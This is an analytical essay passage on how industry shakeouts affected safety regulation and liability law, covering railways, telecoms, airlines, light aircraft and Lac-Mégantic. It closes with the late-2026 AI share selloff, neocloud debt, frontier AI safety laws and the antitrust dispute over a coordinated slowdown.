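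There is some evidence that common ownership made it easier to adopt the air brake. Usselman found that it helped several western railroads fit brakes to their freight cars at about the same time in the early 1880s, although their mountain routes also gave them a stronger reason to do so. Most other companies adopted air brakes only after they found ways to act together without merging, by testing brakes through a trade body, the Master Car Builders' Association.

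Coupling became no safer as the big groups took control. The death rate was higher in every year from 1903 to 1907 than in 1901. Daggett describes crowded yards and too few cars in those years, which would have made the work more dangerous. Better reporting of accidents may also explain part of the rise, as a trade journal suggested at the time.

The rules became stricter even though ownership was concentrated. In 1902 a federal appeals court ruled against W. O. Johnson, a brakeman who lost a hand five days after the Act's deadline. It held that a locomotive was not a "car" under the Act, and that two automatic couplers complied even if they could not couple with each other. In 1903 Congress amended the Act to cover locomotives and nearly all vehicles on interstate lines, and required power brakes on half the cars in each train. The ICC raised that share to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910. These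 changes count against the view that consolidation lets an industry capture its regulator.

### WorldCom, accounting and network outages

The telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002 produced a financial law much faster. Companies had built far more long-distance fibre than they could use, and many could not pay their debts. WorldCom, the second-largest long-distance carrier, hid the damage by recording ordinary running costs as investment. On 25 June 2002 it admitted to misstating more than $3.8 billion, and on 21 July it filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

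President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, five weeks after WorldCom's admission. The Act created a board to oversee auditors and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. The House had already passed a version in April, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, so WorldCom's admission sped up an existing bill. The sinking of the *Titanic* similarly sped up the Radio Act of 1912.

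A telephone company needs the FCC's permission before it stops serving an area, and WorldCom kept its network running throughout its bankruptcy, emerging in 2004 as MCI. Demand eventually caught up with the fibre too (Croucher 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*), although many of the companies that had laid it were gone. Because customers kept their service, the bankruptcies gave legislators little reason to write new rules on reliability.

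The FCC did adopt a new mandate in August 2004, but the reason was national security. Since 1992 it had required wireline telephone companies to report serious outages. It now extended the duty to wireless, satellite and cable telephone services, after a trial of voluntary reporting had given poor results. A company generally has to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and affects enough people that

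users affected × minutes ≥ 900,000.

An outage that cuts off 30,000 people for half an hour meets the threshold, and so does one that cuts off 10,000 people for an hour and a half.

The earlier reports had been public. The Department of Homeland Security argued that detailed accounts of how networks failed would help terrorists choose targets, and the FCC agreed to presume that all reports were confidential. This removed the pressure of publicity, which Victorian governments had relied on in regulating the railways. The FCC could still see which company's network kept failing, but customers could not, and outsiders had less evidence to judge whether the FCC was lenient.

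It is also hard to tell how the mergers affected reliability, because the outage reports are confidential and outsiders cannot compare each company's record before and after its merger. SBC bought AT&T in November 2005 and took its name, Verizon bought MCI in January 2006, and the new AT&T bought BellSouth that December. The mergers did not change the reporting rule, which applies to each outage whatever the size of the company.

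The FCC obtained one safety commitment through its review of AT&T's merger with BellSouth. AT&T agreed to make its disaster-recovery equipment available in BellSouth's territory, which included the coast that Hurricane Katrina had struck in 2005. The commitment did not apply to other companies.

### Whether the new rules last

Laws passed in anger after a crash may not last. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the law professor John Coffee calls the usual pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Reformers get a law through after a crisis, regulators apply it with growing hesitation, enforcement weakens, and eventually legislators cut the law back. He traces this pattern through Sarbanes-Oxley and the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis. Preventing the next crisis has few steady supporters,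 he argues, because even investors' representatives may side with the industry if they fear that strict rules will reduce lending and jobs.

Coffee (2018) found that the retreat from Dodd-Frank had been much faster than the retreats after earlier crises. Coffee wrote that from 2012 the movement in the United States had been almost entirely towards deregulation, while Europe moved more slowly. Canadian evidence suggests a similar cycle in enforcement. Researchers writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2018), who used Ontario's commission as a guide, found that Canadian securities regulators took more action after the 2008 crisis and less in later years.

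Paul Mahoney, whose book the Cato Institute discusses, argues that the usual story about the causes of the Depression doesn't match the data, and that later reforms have repeated the pattern of a crisis, a convenient story and then new rules. The Institute for New Economic Thinking reports no evidence that new rules reduce later misconduct, partly because companies move their activities to places the rules don't cover.

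Railroad safety rules followed a different course. The ICC postponed the Safety Appliance Act while the railroads were weak, but Congress strengthened it in 1903 and again in 1910, when it added requirements for ladders, steps and hand brakes. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that reasonable care did not excuse a railroad for violating the Act. The railroad unions probably explain much of this difference. Investors lose interest in regulation once prices recover, but trainmen faced the same danger every day and had permanent organisations to press their case. McDonald describes the unions as the leading supporters of stronger regulation from the 1880s to his own time.

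Safety reforms without such steady support can also be short-lived. The Air Safety Board lasted less than two years, and the FCC's ruling on network security lasted ten months.

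## Who pays: liability after a shakeout

A bereaved family can sue a company without waiting for a regulator, so liability may still deter carelessness after legislators postpone or withdraw a safety rule. But winning in court is worth little if the company cannot pay, and shakeouts leave many companies insolvent.

### A precaution that only a rich company buys

Suppose a precaution costs a company $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm from 1% to 0.1%. It prevents an average of $9 million of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But a company worth $200 million can lose no more than that. The precaution would cut its expected damages from $2 million a year to $0.2 million, so the company would do better not to spend $5 million to save $1.8 million, even if it is making good profits.

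Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986) analysed it formally in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, with the example of an electric utility worth $200 million whose nuclear plant could cause $1 billion of harm. In the earlier example, a company with assets of y saves 0.009 × y a year by buying the precaution, so it does so only if its assets exceed about $556 million.

| Who runs the site | Most it can lose | Yearly saving in expected damages | Buys the $5 million precaution? |
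|---|---|---|---|
| One small company | $200 million | $1.8 million | No |
| Two such companies, merged | $400 million | $3.6 million | No |
| Three such companies, merged | $600 million | $5.4 million | Yes |
| A company that can pay for the whole loss | $1,000 million | $9 million | Yes |
| That company's subsidiary, with $50 million | $50 million | $0.45 million | No |

The table covers the case where each small company ran one dangerous site and every site needs its own precaution. A merger restores the incentive to take precautions because an accident at any one site puts the assets of every site at risk.

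A large company can put its dangerous business into a thinly funded subsidiary, which removes the incentive that liability creates to operate safely. Limited liability protects a parent company as it does any other shareholder. An industry can therefore look concentrated while the companies that run its most dangerous operations have few assets to lose.

These figures are for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless, so buying the precaution removes its liability, and the threshold falls from $556 million to $500 million. Shavell shows that the threshold is also lower under negligence in more general cases, so a negligence rule can lead some companies to take care when strict liability would not.

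Compulsory insurance is the most obvious remedy. Full cover at a fair price would cost the company $10 million a year without the precaution and $1 million with it, so the company would buy the precaution. It would not insure voluntarily, because it would be paying $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million. Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can check what the company does. If the premium is the same whether or not the company is careful, an insured company gains nothing from being careful and may take less care than an uninsured one.

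The law can instead require a minimum level of assets, but that shuts out some companies that could have paid for the harm they were likely to cause. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), he raises the same objection to insurance requirements. Making a parent company pay works if the parent can control its subsidiary. Safety mandates can require precautions directly, but a company that obeys them still doesn't pay for the accidents that happen anyway.

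### The laws of 1846

Before 1846, an English railway company had to compensate a passenger it injured through negligence, but if it killed him, his family had no claim because his right to sue ended at his death.

The deodand was the nearest thing to a penalty for a death. An inquest jury could declare that an object had caused a death, set a value on it and make it forfeit to the Crown or to a local holder of the Crown's right. The owner often paid the value instead. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes juries doing this for centuries with objects such as ladders and casks. In about 1840 they began to value trains, at £500, £800 and eventually £2,000. After nine people died in a railway accident at Sonning on Christmas Eve 1841, the jury imposed a deodand of £1,000 and blamed the company for putting third-class carriages where heavy goods could crush them.

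Railway companies challenged many of these awards in the Court of Queen's Bench, which often quashed them on technical grounds. Thomas Wakley, an MP and the coroner for Middlesex, consulted the Attorney General about one £2,000 deodand and was told it would stand, but the court quashed it.

In 1846 Lord Campbell introduced one bill to abolish deodands and another to let victims' families sue. He told the Lords that railway influence would strengthen resistance in the Commons, where a single company could muster eighty votes (Hansard). But the Commons voted 51 to 6 against delaying the bills for another inquiry (Hansard). The *Fatal Accidents Act 1846* gave the victim's husband, wife, parents and children a claim whenever the victim could have sued if he had lived. Campbell expected juries to teach a lesson to companies that ran their lines with "false economy" (Hansard).

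The railway companies' aims are less clear. Kirton-Darling cites historians who trace the end of deodands to lobbying by the companies, while Campbell expected the companies to oppose his reform. Both could be right, since the companies had reason to dislike deodands and to fear lawsuits. If so, they ended up worse off, because they escaped a penalty that judges were already quashing and took on a liability that soon cost them far more.

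The Lords were already debating a compensation bill in April 1845, six months before railway shares began to fall, so the crash did not prompt the reform. Campbell said then that he was reluctant to abolish deodands until there was another check on negligence (Hansard).

### Ten years of asking for a cap

In 1860 a cracked rail on the Great Northern Railway caused an accident that killed a landowner named Pym. He left no will, so his property went to his eldest son. The following year a jury awarded £1,500 to each of his eight other children and £1,000 to his widow, £13,000 in all. The Spectator, a weekly magazine, warned that half a dozen such verdicts could wipe out a quarter's profits, and proposed a legal cap on damages like the one shipowners had. It doubted that large awards made railways safer, because shareholders paid them while the engineer responsible paid nothing.

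The companies were uniting against Campbell's Act when two serious collisions, at Clayton Tunnel near Brighton and at Kentish Town in London, damaged their case. An 1861 article in Charles Dickens's magazine (Dickens Journals Online) accused them of wanting it to be "cheapest of all to kill a passenger outright".

In May 1863 Sir James Fergusson asked the Commons to limit damages to £400 for first-class passengers, £300 for second-class and £200 for third-class. Under his proposal, passengers who wanted more could buy insurance from the railway. His most striking example, recorded in Hansard, was an accident on the Whitehaven Junction Railway in 1861. No one broke a bone, but 30 of the 34 passengers claimed, and the company paid £9,436 in compensation and £741 in legal costs, more than two years' dividends.

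H. S. Thompson of the North Eastern Railway argued that the poverty of railway companies caused far more accidents than speed did, and that large damages awards would leave them unable to pay for safety. He had a point about companies close to ruin, but a cap on damages would also have protected rich companies like his own, which could afford both damages and repairs. The Solicitor General objected that passengers would be paying a company to insure them against its own wrongdoing. The Commons rejected the bill by 90 votes to 70 (Hansard).

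MPs with railway interests proposed caps on damages in 1868, two years after a financial crisis had bankrupted several railway companies. According to Hansard, Stephen Cave, speaking for the Board of Trade, said the public's real protection was the companies' fear of heavy damages. He also pointed out that nothing in the scheme would secure the insurance money if a company became insolvent. The MPs withdrew their proposal.

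The railway companies tried again to limit compensation in 1870, citing an accident at New Cross in which the passengers had paid £16 in fares and the company had already paid £45,000 in damages. George Shaw Lefevre replied for the government that compensation took only a small percentage of the railways' gross receipts (Hansard). A select committee then proposed a special tribunal instead of juries or, failing that, caps of £1,000, £500 and £300. The Spectator's *Compensation for Railway Accidents* now opposed a cap unless the companies also agreed to pay for accidents that were not their fault. In February 1871 the government declined to legislate (Hansard). The only limit the companies had won was £100, on cheap workmen's trains in London.

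These defeats are good evidence against the view that consolidation lets companies control the law. By 1870 a few large companies owned most of the industry and had many directors in Parliament, yet they could not get a general cap on their liability. However, their liability to passengers helped them avoid safety mandates. Shaw Lefevre told MPs that Parliament's settled policy was to let the companies run the railways and hold them responsible for negligence. The Board of Trade had refused to make the block system compulsory for the same reason.

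### Passengers, workers and neighbours

In Victorian Britain, railway passengers usually won their claims and railway workers usually lost. *The Tay Bridge disaster and the major personal injury claim* (Shiels, 2015) quotes the legal historian R. W. Kostal, who attributes this pattern to the judges. The companies challenged the law on passenger accidents as hard as they could, but judges did not change its main rules between 1840 and 1875.

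When the Tay Bridge collapsed under a train in December 1879, the North British Railway settled all the claims privately. The largest came from the widow of David Jobson, a Dundee merchant with five children. Her solicitor first asked for £20,000. The company's secretary offered £3,500, based on Jobson's taxable income of £400 a year, and they settled at £5,400. The surviving papers do not mention an insurer, so the railway may have paid out of its own funds.

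A railway worker had a much weaker claim than a passenger because of a rule called common employment. The company had to pay a passenger injured by a signalman's mistake, but not the train's fireman if the same mistake injured him. Judges reasoned that the fireman had accepted the risks of the job along with the wages. Kirton-Darling adds that poor families often could not afford the legal steps needed to claim, and that courts compensated them only for financial losses.

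An Act of 1880 let workers sue their employers over some mistakes by colleagues, including those in charge of signals, points or trains. But workers could sign away this right, and the London & North Western, the largest railway company, had its staff do so in return for a company insurance scheme. In 1897 Parliament finally made employers in dangerous trades, including railways, compensate injured workers regardless of fault.

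Farmers whose crops caught fire from locomotive sparks also did badly. Wilde (2019), in *Railway sparks*, found that courts shielded railway companies from most of these claims because Parliament had authorised the companies to run trains. Railway interests in Parliament blocked a stricter law, and an Act of 1905 let farmers claim only up to a low limit. Parliament had refused to cap passengers' claims, and it probably treated farmers differently because few voters had crops beside a railway line.

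### American railroads and the Act of 1908

American courts adopted the same rules. American Heritage describes the case of Farwell, an engineer who lost his right hand when a switchman's carelessness derailed his locomotive. The Massachusetts court held that he had accepted the risk when he took a well-paid job.

After the crash of 1893, whether people hurt by an insolvent railroad collected damages could depend on the date of the accident. Federal courts generally ranked those injured before a receivership behind the holders of the railroad's mortgage bonds, who could take nearly everything a heavily indebted company had and leave valid claims worthless. People injured while a receiver was running the trains did better, because courts treated their damages as an operating cost.

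Congress widened liability once the railroads had recovered. The Supreme Court struck down its first attempt, passed in 1906, because the law also covered workers outside interstate commerce. The Federal Employers' Liability Act of 22 April 1908 covered only interstate railroads and made them pay when their own negligence, or that of another employee, injured a worker. A worker's own carelessness reduced the damages but no longer barred the claim, and it did not count if the railroad had broken a safety law and the violation contributed to the injury. Contracts in which workers gave up these rights were void.

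The big railroad groups had already formed by then, so consolidation had not protected the companies from stricter liability. It may even have made the law more useful, since an injured brakeman could now collect from a solvent company. The unions that had campaigned for safer couplers also pressed for this law, and railroad workers still sue under it.

### Airlines start with a cap and lose it

International airlines had a cap on liability almost from the beginning. The Warsaw Convention, which governments signed on 12 October 1929, less than two weeks before the Wall Street crash, limited what an airline owed for a passenger's death or injury to 125,000 gold francs, or about $8,300. In exchange, passengers did not have to prove negligence. The airline had to pay up to the limit unless it could show it had taken all necessary measures to prevent the harm. An airline guilty of wilful misconduct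 lost the cap.

The drafters had been working on the treaty since the mid-1920s and wanted to protect a young industry in which one crash could ruin a company. The cap was therefore a response to the industry's weakness, not to its shakeout. It did not apply to domestic flights in the United States, where state law decided what an airline owed.

A 1955 protocol doubled the Warsaw Convention's limit on airlines' liability for each passenger, but the United States still thought it too low and threatened to leave the convention. In 1966 airlines flying to and from the country agreed to a limit of $75,000 and gave up the defence that they had taken every precaution. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, killing 269 people, families could recover more than that only by proving wilful misconduct.

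In the 1990s many large airlines voluntarily gave up the limits on their liability. They could by then insure against very large claims, so unlimited liability no longer threatened to close them after a single crash. The Montreal Convention of 1999, in force since 2003, has no overall cap. Airlines must now pay proven losses up to about $200,000 for each passenger without proof of fault, and anything above that unless they can show they were not negligent.

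A crisis can lead lawmakers to restore a cap on liability. Eleven days after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance cover. It also created a public fund, which paid more than $7 billion to victims and families who gave up the right to sue the airlines. Without the cap, the claims could have bankrupted American and United, so victims might have collected less by suing.

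### The light-aircraft makers

American manufacturers delivered about 17,800 private and business aircraft in 1978 and only about 930 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986, and Piper, another leading maker, went into bankruptcy in 1991. This shakeout is included for comparison because no speculative boom came before it, but it led directly to a change in liability rules.

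Light-aircraft manufacturers blamed lawsuits for their decline. A light aircraft can fly for forty years, and until 1994 a company could face a claim over any defect in an aircraft it had sold decades earlier. By the industry's own estimates, its liability costs rose from about $24 million a year in the late 1970s to more than $200 million in the mid-1980s, while it had fewer and fewer new aircraft to spread them over.

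That cannot explain the whole collapse. Four-fifths of the decline to the 1994 low had already happened by 1982, when deliveries were about 4,300. The United States was then in a recession with very high interest rates, and buyers could choose from many good used aircraft built in the 1970s.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of August 1994 barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over accidents involving aircraft more than 18 years old. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not in scheduled passenger service. The 18 years start again for any part that an owner replaces. A manufacturer that hid a defect from the FAA is not protected, and people injured on the ground can still sue.

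Cessna had promised to resume production if Congress passed the law, and it built a new factory in Kansas. American aircraft deliveries reached about 2,800 in 2000, three times the 1994 figure but less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. The booming economy of the late 1990s probably explains some of that recovery.

The law may also have made flying safer, which the judgment-proof model would not predict. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that an aircraft became about 14% less likely to have an accident once its maker was no longer liable. Owners flew somewhat less, especially at night, and took more precautions. In Shavell's model only the injurer can prevent an accident, but pilots and owners also affect the risk, and they are more careful when they cannot expect to recover damages from a manufacturer. The result would not carry over to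 airline passengers, who can do little to prevent a crash.

### Twenty-five cents for a failed call

Telecoms companies limited their liability by contract long before the boom of the 1990s. Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph business after buying its main rivals in 1866, printed a condition on its message forms that limited its liability to the price of the message unless the sender paid 50% more to have it repeated back. A one-letter mistake in a $1.15 telegram caused a dealer named Primrose to lose more than $20,000 on wool he had not meant to buy. The Supreme Court upheld the condition in his case in 1894.

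Telephone companies put similar terms in the price lists they filed with regulators, and later in their customer contracts. A customer who loses service typically gets a credit for the time it was out. On a $30-a-month plan, the credit for a six-hour outage is about 25 cents. Courts usually enforce these limits unless the company was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. In 1999 Congress gave mobile companies the same legal protection for failed 911 calls that landline companies had, and in 2008 it extended this to internet telephone services.

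Mergers do not make telecoms safer, because a large company that owes 25 cents for a failed call has as little to lose in a lawsuit as a bankrupt one. After the 2014 outage that cut off 911 calls in seven states, the companies involved paid settlements to the government, not to the people whose calls had failed. The telecoms shakeout left these limits on liability in place, so regulators had to create the incentive for safety that damages create in other industries.

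### Lac-Mégantic

Consolidation can also leave dangerous work to small companies that could never pay for a serious accident. Large railways sell lines that earn too little, and the buyers are often new or lightly funded. Canadian Pacific sold its line through Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in the 1990s. The group that bought it went bankrupt, and the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA) took over the line in 2003. MMA's chairman, Edward Burkhardt, had earlier run Wisconsin Central, the regional railroad that the FRA used as an example of a troubled merger.

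On the night of 5 July 2013, the engineer, working alone, parked a train of 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above the town. He set seven handbrakes and left one locomotive running to keep the air brakes on. That locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled about seven miles and derailed in the town centre, where the burning oil killed 47 people. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the train had needed at least 17 handbrakes, and that MMA had repaired the locomotive's engine months earlier with a material that did not last.

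MMA had C$25 million of liability insurance and filed for bankruptcy a month after the disaster. Victims and governments received a settlement of about C$450 million. About 25 other companies linked to the shipment, including oil suppliers and owners of the tank cars, paid nearly all of it in return for an end to the lawsuits against them. Canadian Pacific, which had hauled the oil as far as Montreal, refused to contribute, and in December 2022 Quebec's Superior Court ruled that it was not liable.

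Being judgment-proof explains at most part of MMA's carelessness. Setting ten more handbrakes would have taken one man less than an hour, and a richer railway's engineer might have made the same mistake. But supervision, training and proper engine repairs cost money, and an insurer with C$450 million at risk would have had more reason to check them than one with C$25 million at risk.

In 2015 Canada passed a law that set minimum insurance for railways according to how much dangerous cargo they carry, from C$25 million to C$1 billion. If an accident involves crude oil, the railway is liable up to its minimum insurance without proof of fault. A fund financed by a levy of C$1.65 on each tonne of crude oil covers losses above that. Tying the minimum to cargo partly answers Shavell's objection that such rules exclude small companies, since a railway that carries little or no oil needs no more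 insurance than MMA had. The insurance makes victims more likely to receive compensation, but it will make railways more careful only if insurers inspect them and charge the careless ones more.

### Wider, capped or stranded?

Shakeouts pushed liability law in both directions. Caps tended to come when an industry was weak or could plausibly claim to be, as with airlines in 1929 and 2001 and aircraft makers in 1994. Legislators widened liability when companies could afford it, as with American railroads in 1908 and airlines by 1999. This pattern suggests that caps are more likely soon after a market crash and easier to remove once the industry has consolidated. Telephone companies are the main exception, because they were rich but kept their limits. Regulators had accepted those limits as part of the price of the service, and the families of people who died after a failed call were too few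 and scattered to campaign against them.

The most direct effect of a shakeout was to leave victims with valid claims against companies that could not pay. Bankruptcy left people injured by American railroads before 1893 in this position, and the sale of an unwanted line did the same to victims at Lac-Mégantic. British passengers mostly avoided this problem because their railways had raised money from shareholders and borrowed little. Mergers solved it only where the surviving company kept the dangerous work under its own name and its own assets at risk.

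## The AI market and its safety rules at the end of 2026

Shares in AI companies have been falling since October 2026, but the companies are still building. British railways were in a similar position at the end of 1845, when share prices had begun to fall but construction spending would rise for two more years. Unlike those railways, the largest AI companies have asked the government to help them slow down together.

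### The fall in AI shares

Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, peaked on 6 October 2026. By 20 November they had fallen 47.5%, and the Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, had fallen 17.9% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Croucher reports that the Nasdaq fell 10% in the last week of that period, its steepest weekly fall since 2020.

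Some of this had little to do with the prospects of AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. The Federal Reserve was also raising interest rates, which makes profits expected far in the future worth less today. Nvidia's sales for the quarter were $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier.

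Investors were less sure that Nvidia's customers could earn back what they were spending. Croucher cites a European Central Bank review which found that most hyperscalers, giant cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, had spent more cash in 2026 than their operations brought in and were increasingly filling the gap with debt. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own target. Technology shares fell more than 3.8% on 4 December. The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reports that most American shares were rising during trading that day, so the selling was concentrated in one industry.

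Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public during the worst week of the selloff, in the largest flotation in history. The shares started at $83 on 19 November, reached $115.10 that day and closed at $88.91 the next. CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) reports that they fell again on 24 November, after a one-day rally in technology shares. Even so, a leading developer could raise a record sum from shareholders, who cannot force it into bankruptcy if profits disappoint.

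### Borrowed money and the neoclouds

Neoclouds, which borrow heavily to build data centres and rent out the computing capacity, are the companies under most strain. CoreWeave, one of the largest, reported debt of $35.6 billion at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). By October its debt was about $50 billion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). Bonds that CoreWeave had issued in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% by mid-October, because investors would buy them only at a much lower price.

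Investors can insure a company's debt by paying a yearly premium to a seller who covers the loss if the company defaults. In October the premium on CoreWeave's debt was about 12% of the sum insured. Suppose a default would cost lenders 60% of their money, a common assumption. The premium then covers the seller's expected losses if the chance of default is 0.12/0.60, or 20% a year. Over five years that comes to

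1 − exp(−0.20 × 5) = 63%,

which matches the figure that Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, takes from Reuters. The premium reached a record 13.14% on 25 November, according to Prior's *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (2026), and the same calculation then gives about 67%.

These numbers probably overstate the danger, because insurance sellers charge for taking a risk as well as for their expected losses. They also depend on how much lenders could recover. If the chips had lost most of their value by the time of a default, and lenders lost 80% of their money, a 12% premium would imply a 53% chance of default.

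Much of the industry's money also circulates among a few companies. Minevich describes chipmakers that invest in AI companies, which buy their chips, and cloud providers that invest in AI developers, which commit billions to renting their computers. Lenders rely on those commitments when they finance data centres. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio data centre campus for OpenAI, its customer, and has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032. If such a customer failed, Nvidia would lose a buyer and also have to pay the customer's bills.

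Some of the debt is safer than this suggests. Stanciuc reports in *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (2026) that Lambda, another neocloud, borrowed about $1 billion for chips that Microsoft will lease. Repayment therefore depends on one of the richest companies in the world. Feeley argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (2026) that lenders now ask mainly whether a borrower has income that does not depend on the price of computing.

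### No shakeout yet

A fall in share prices becomes a shakeout only when many firms start to fail or merge. By early December, no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) had failed or sold itself to a rival during the decline. Shares in three large neoclouds, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, were still trading on 4 December, when The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) listed all three among the day's losers. CoreWeave lost 12.23%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026).

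There are signs that a shakeout may be coming. Minevich puts global investment in AI companies at $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. Money for newcomers was therefore shrinking before share prices peaked. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* treats a wave of failures as still ahead. Elon Musk predicted in October that more than 200 neoclouds faced "guppy-level death and consolidation". His company SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion to buy chips, according to Feeley, so he would gain if its competitors failed.

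The British neocloud Nscale shows how hard it is to interpret single events. In July, before the fall, it was growing and bought the software company Anyscale for about $1.65 billion to add a new line of business (Dina, 2026, *Nscale buys Anyscale for about $1.65bn to move up the AI stack*). In October Microsoft cancelled its contract for Nscale's planned data centre in Essex, which put Nscale's flotation in doubt. But grid officials could not supply enough power to the site until the 2030s (Wheatley, 2026, *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*), so the contract might have failed in a boom too.

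If a large neocloud does fail, its computers will probably keep running under someone else, as bankrupt railroads did. An adviser quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expects buyers to take over the assets at a lower price. If the AI company xAI defaults on a 2025 loan, its lenders can take over its cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis and rent it out. In *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, McNulty (2026) doubts that lenders would want to do this, because hardware on that scale breaks constantly and its value depends on keeping the engineers who know how to repair it.

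### What the law asks of frontier developers

Most AI safety laws apply to frontier developers. The firms most likely to fail are neoclouds, which mainly own the computers on which other companies train and run models, so these laws largely don't cover them. In the 1890s, by contrast, the insolvent railroads ran the dangerous trains themselves.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
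|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, and annual independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Federal evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
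| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Government approval before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The state laws rely mainly on public disclosure. A company writes and publishes its own safety framework, much as a Victorian railway had to publish its progress with brakes and signals. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's law as the first to do so.

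New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. OpenAI currently takes in that much revenue in about ten minutes. California's maximum is also $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Neither law decides who must compensate the victims of an AI accident, so victims would have to rely on the ordinary law on negligence and defective products.

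The federal government has gained more power over AI model releases than its formal rules suggest. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let officials test leading models for up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as licensing in practice.

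This arrangement is quick, but outsiders cannot easily judge it. In November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information. The arrangement resembles the Board of Trade's old practice of holding up railway companies' bills.

Congress has passed none of the three bills. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act has the clearest liability provision, which makes developers responsible for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

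Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). By Carpenter and Moss's test, this proves that a company lobbied over its own regulation, but it does not prove capture, because Congress has not adopted the draft.

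### The dispute over slowing down together

In mid-September 2026, about three weeks before Nvidia's shares peaked, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay warning that unchecked AI development could end in catastrophe. He asked the industry to slow down and the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon supported him. Days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

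A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to faster rivals, so each developer has a reason to want an agreement. But American competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, because customers then pay more or get worse products. Some legal experts mentioned in Yildirim's article think a coordinated pause could be an illegal restriction of output. Amodei therefore wanted either a standards body or waivers from the government.

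Lehane did not expect OpenAI to need a waiver. He pointed out that airlines may already share sensitive safety information, and Obama-era government guidance lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks. These are good precedents for joint safety research and warnings about dangerous behaviour in models, but weaker ones for a slowdown, because airlines that pool accident reports do not jointly decide how many flights to run.

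AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX over an alleged public agreement to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Companies have meanwhile asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration says the companies want protection from competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

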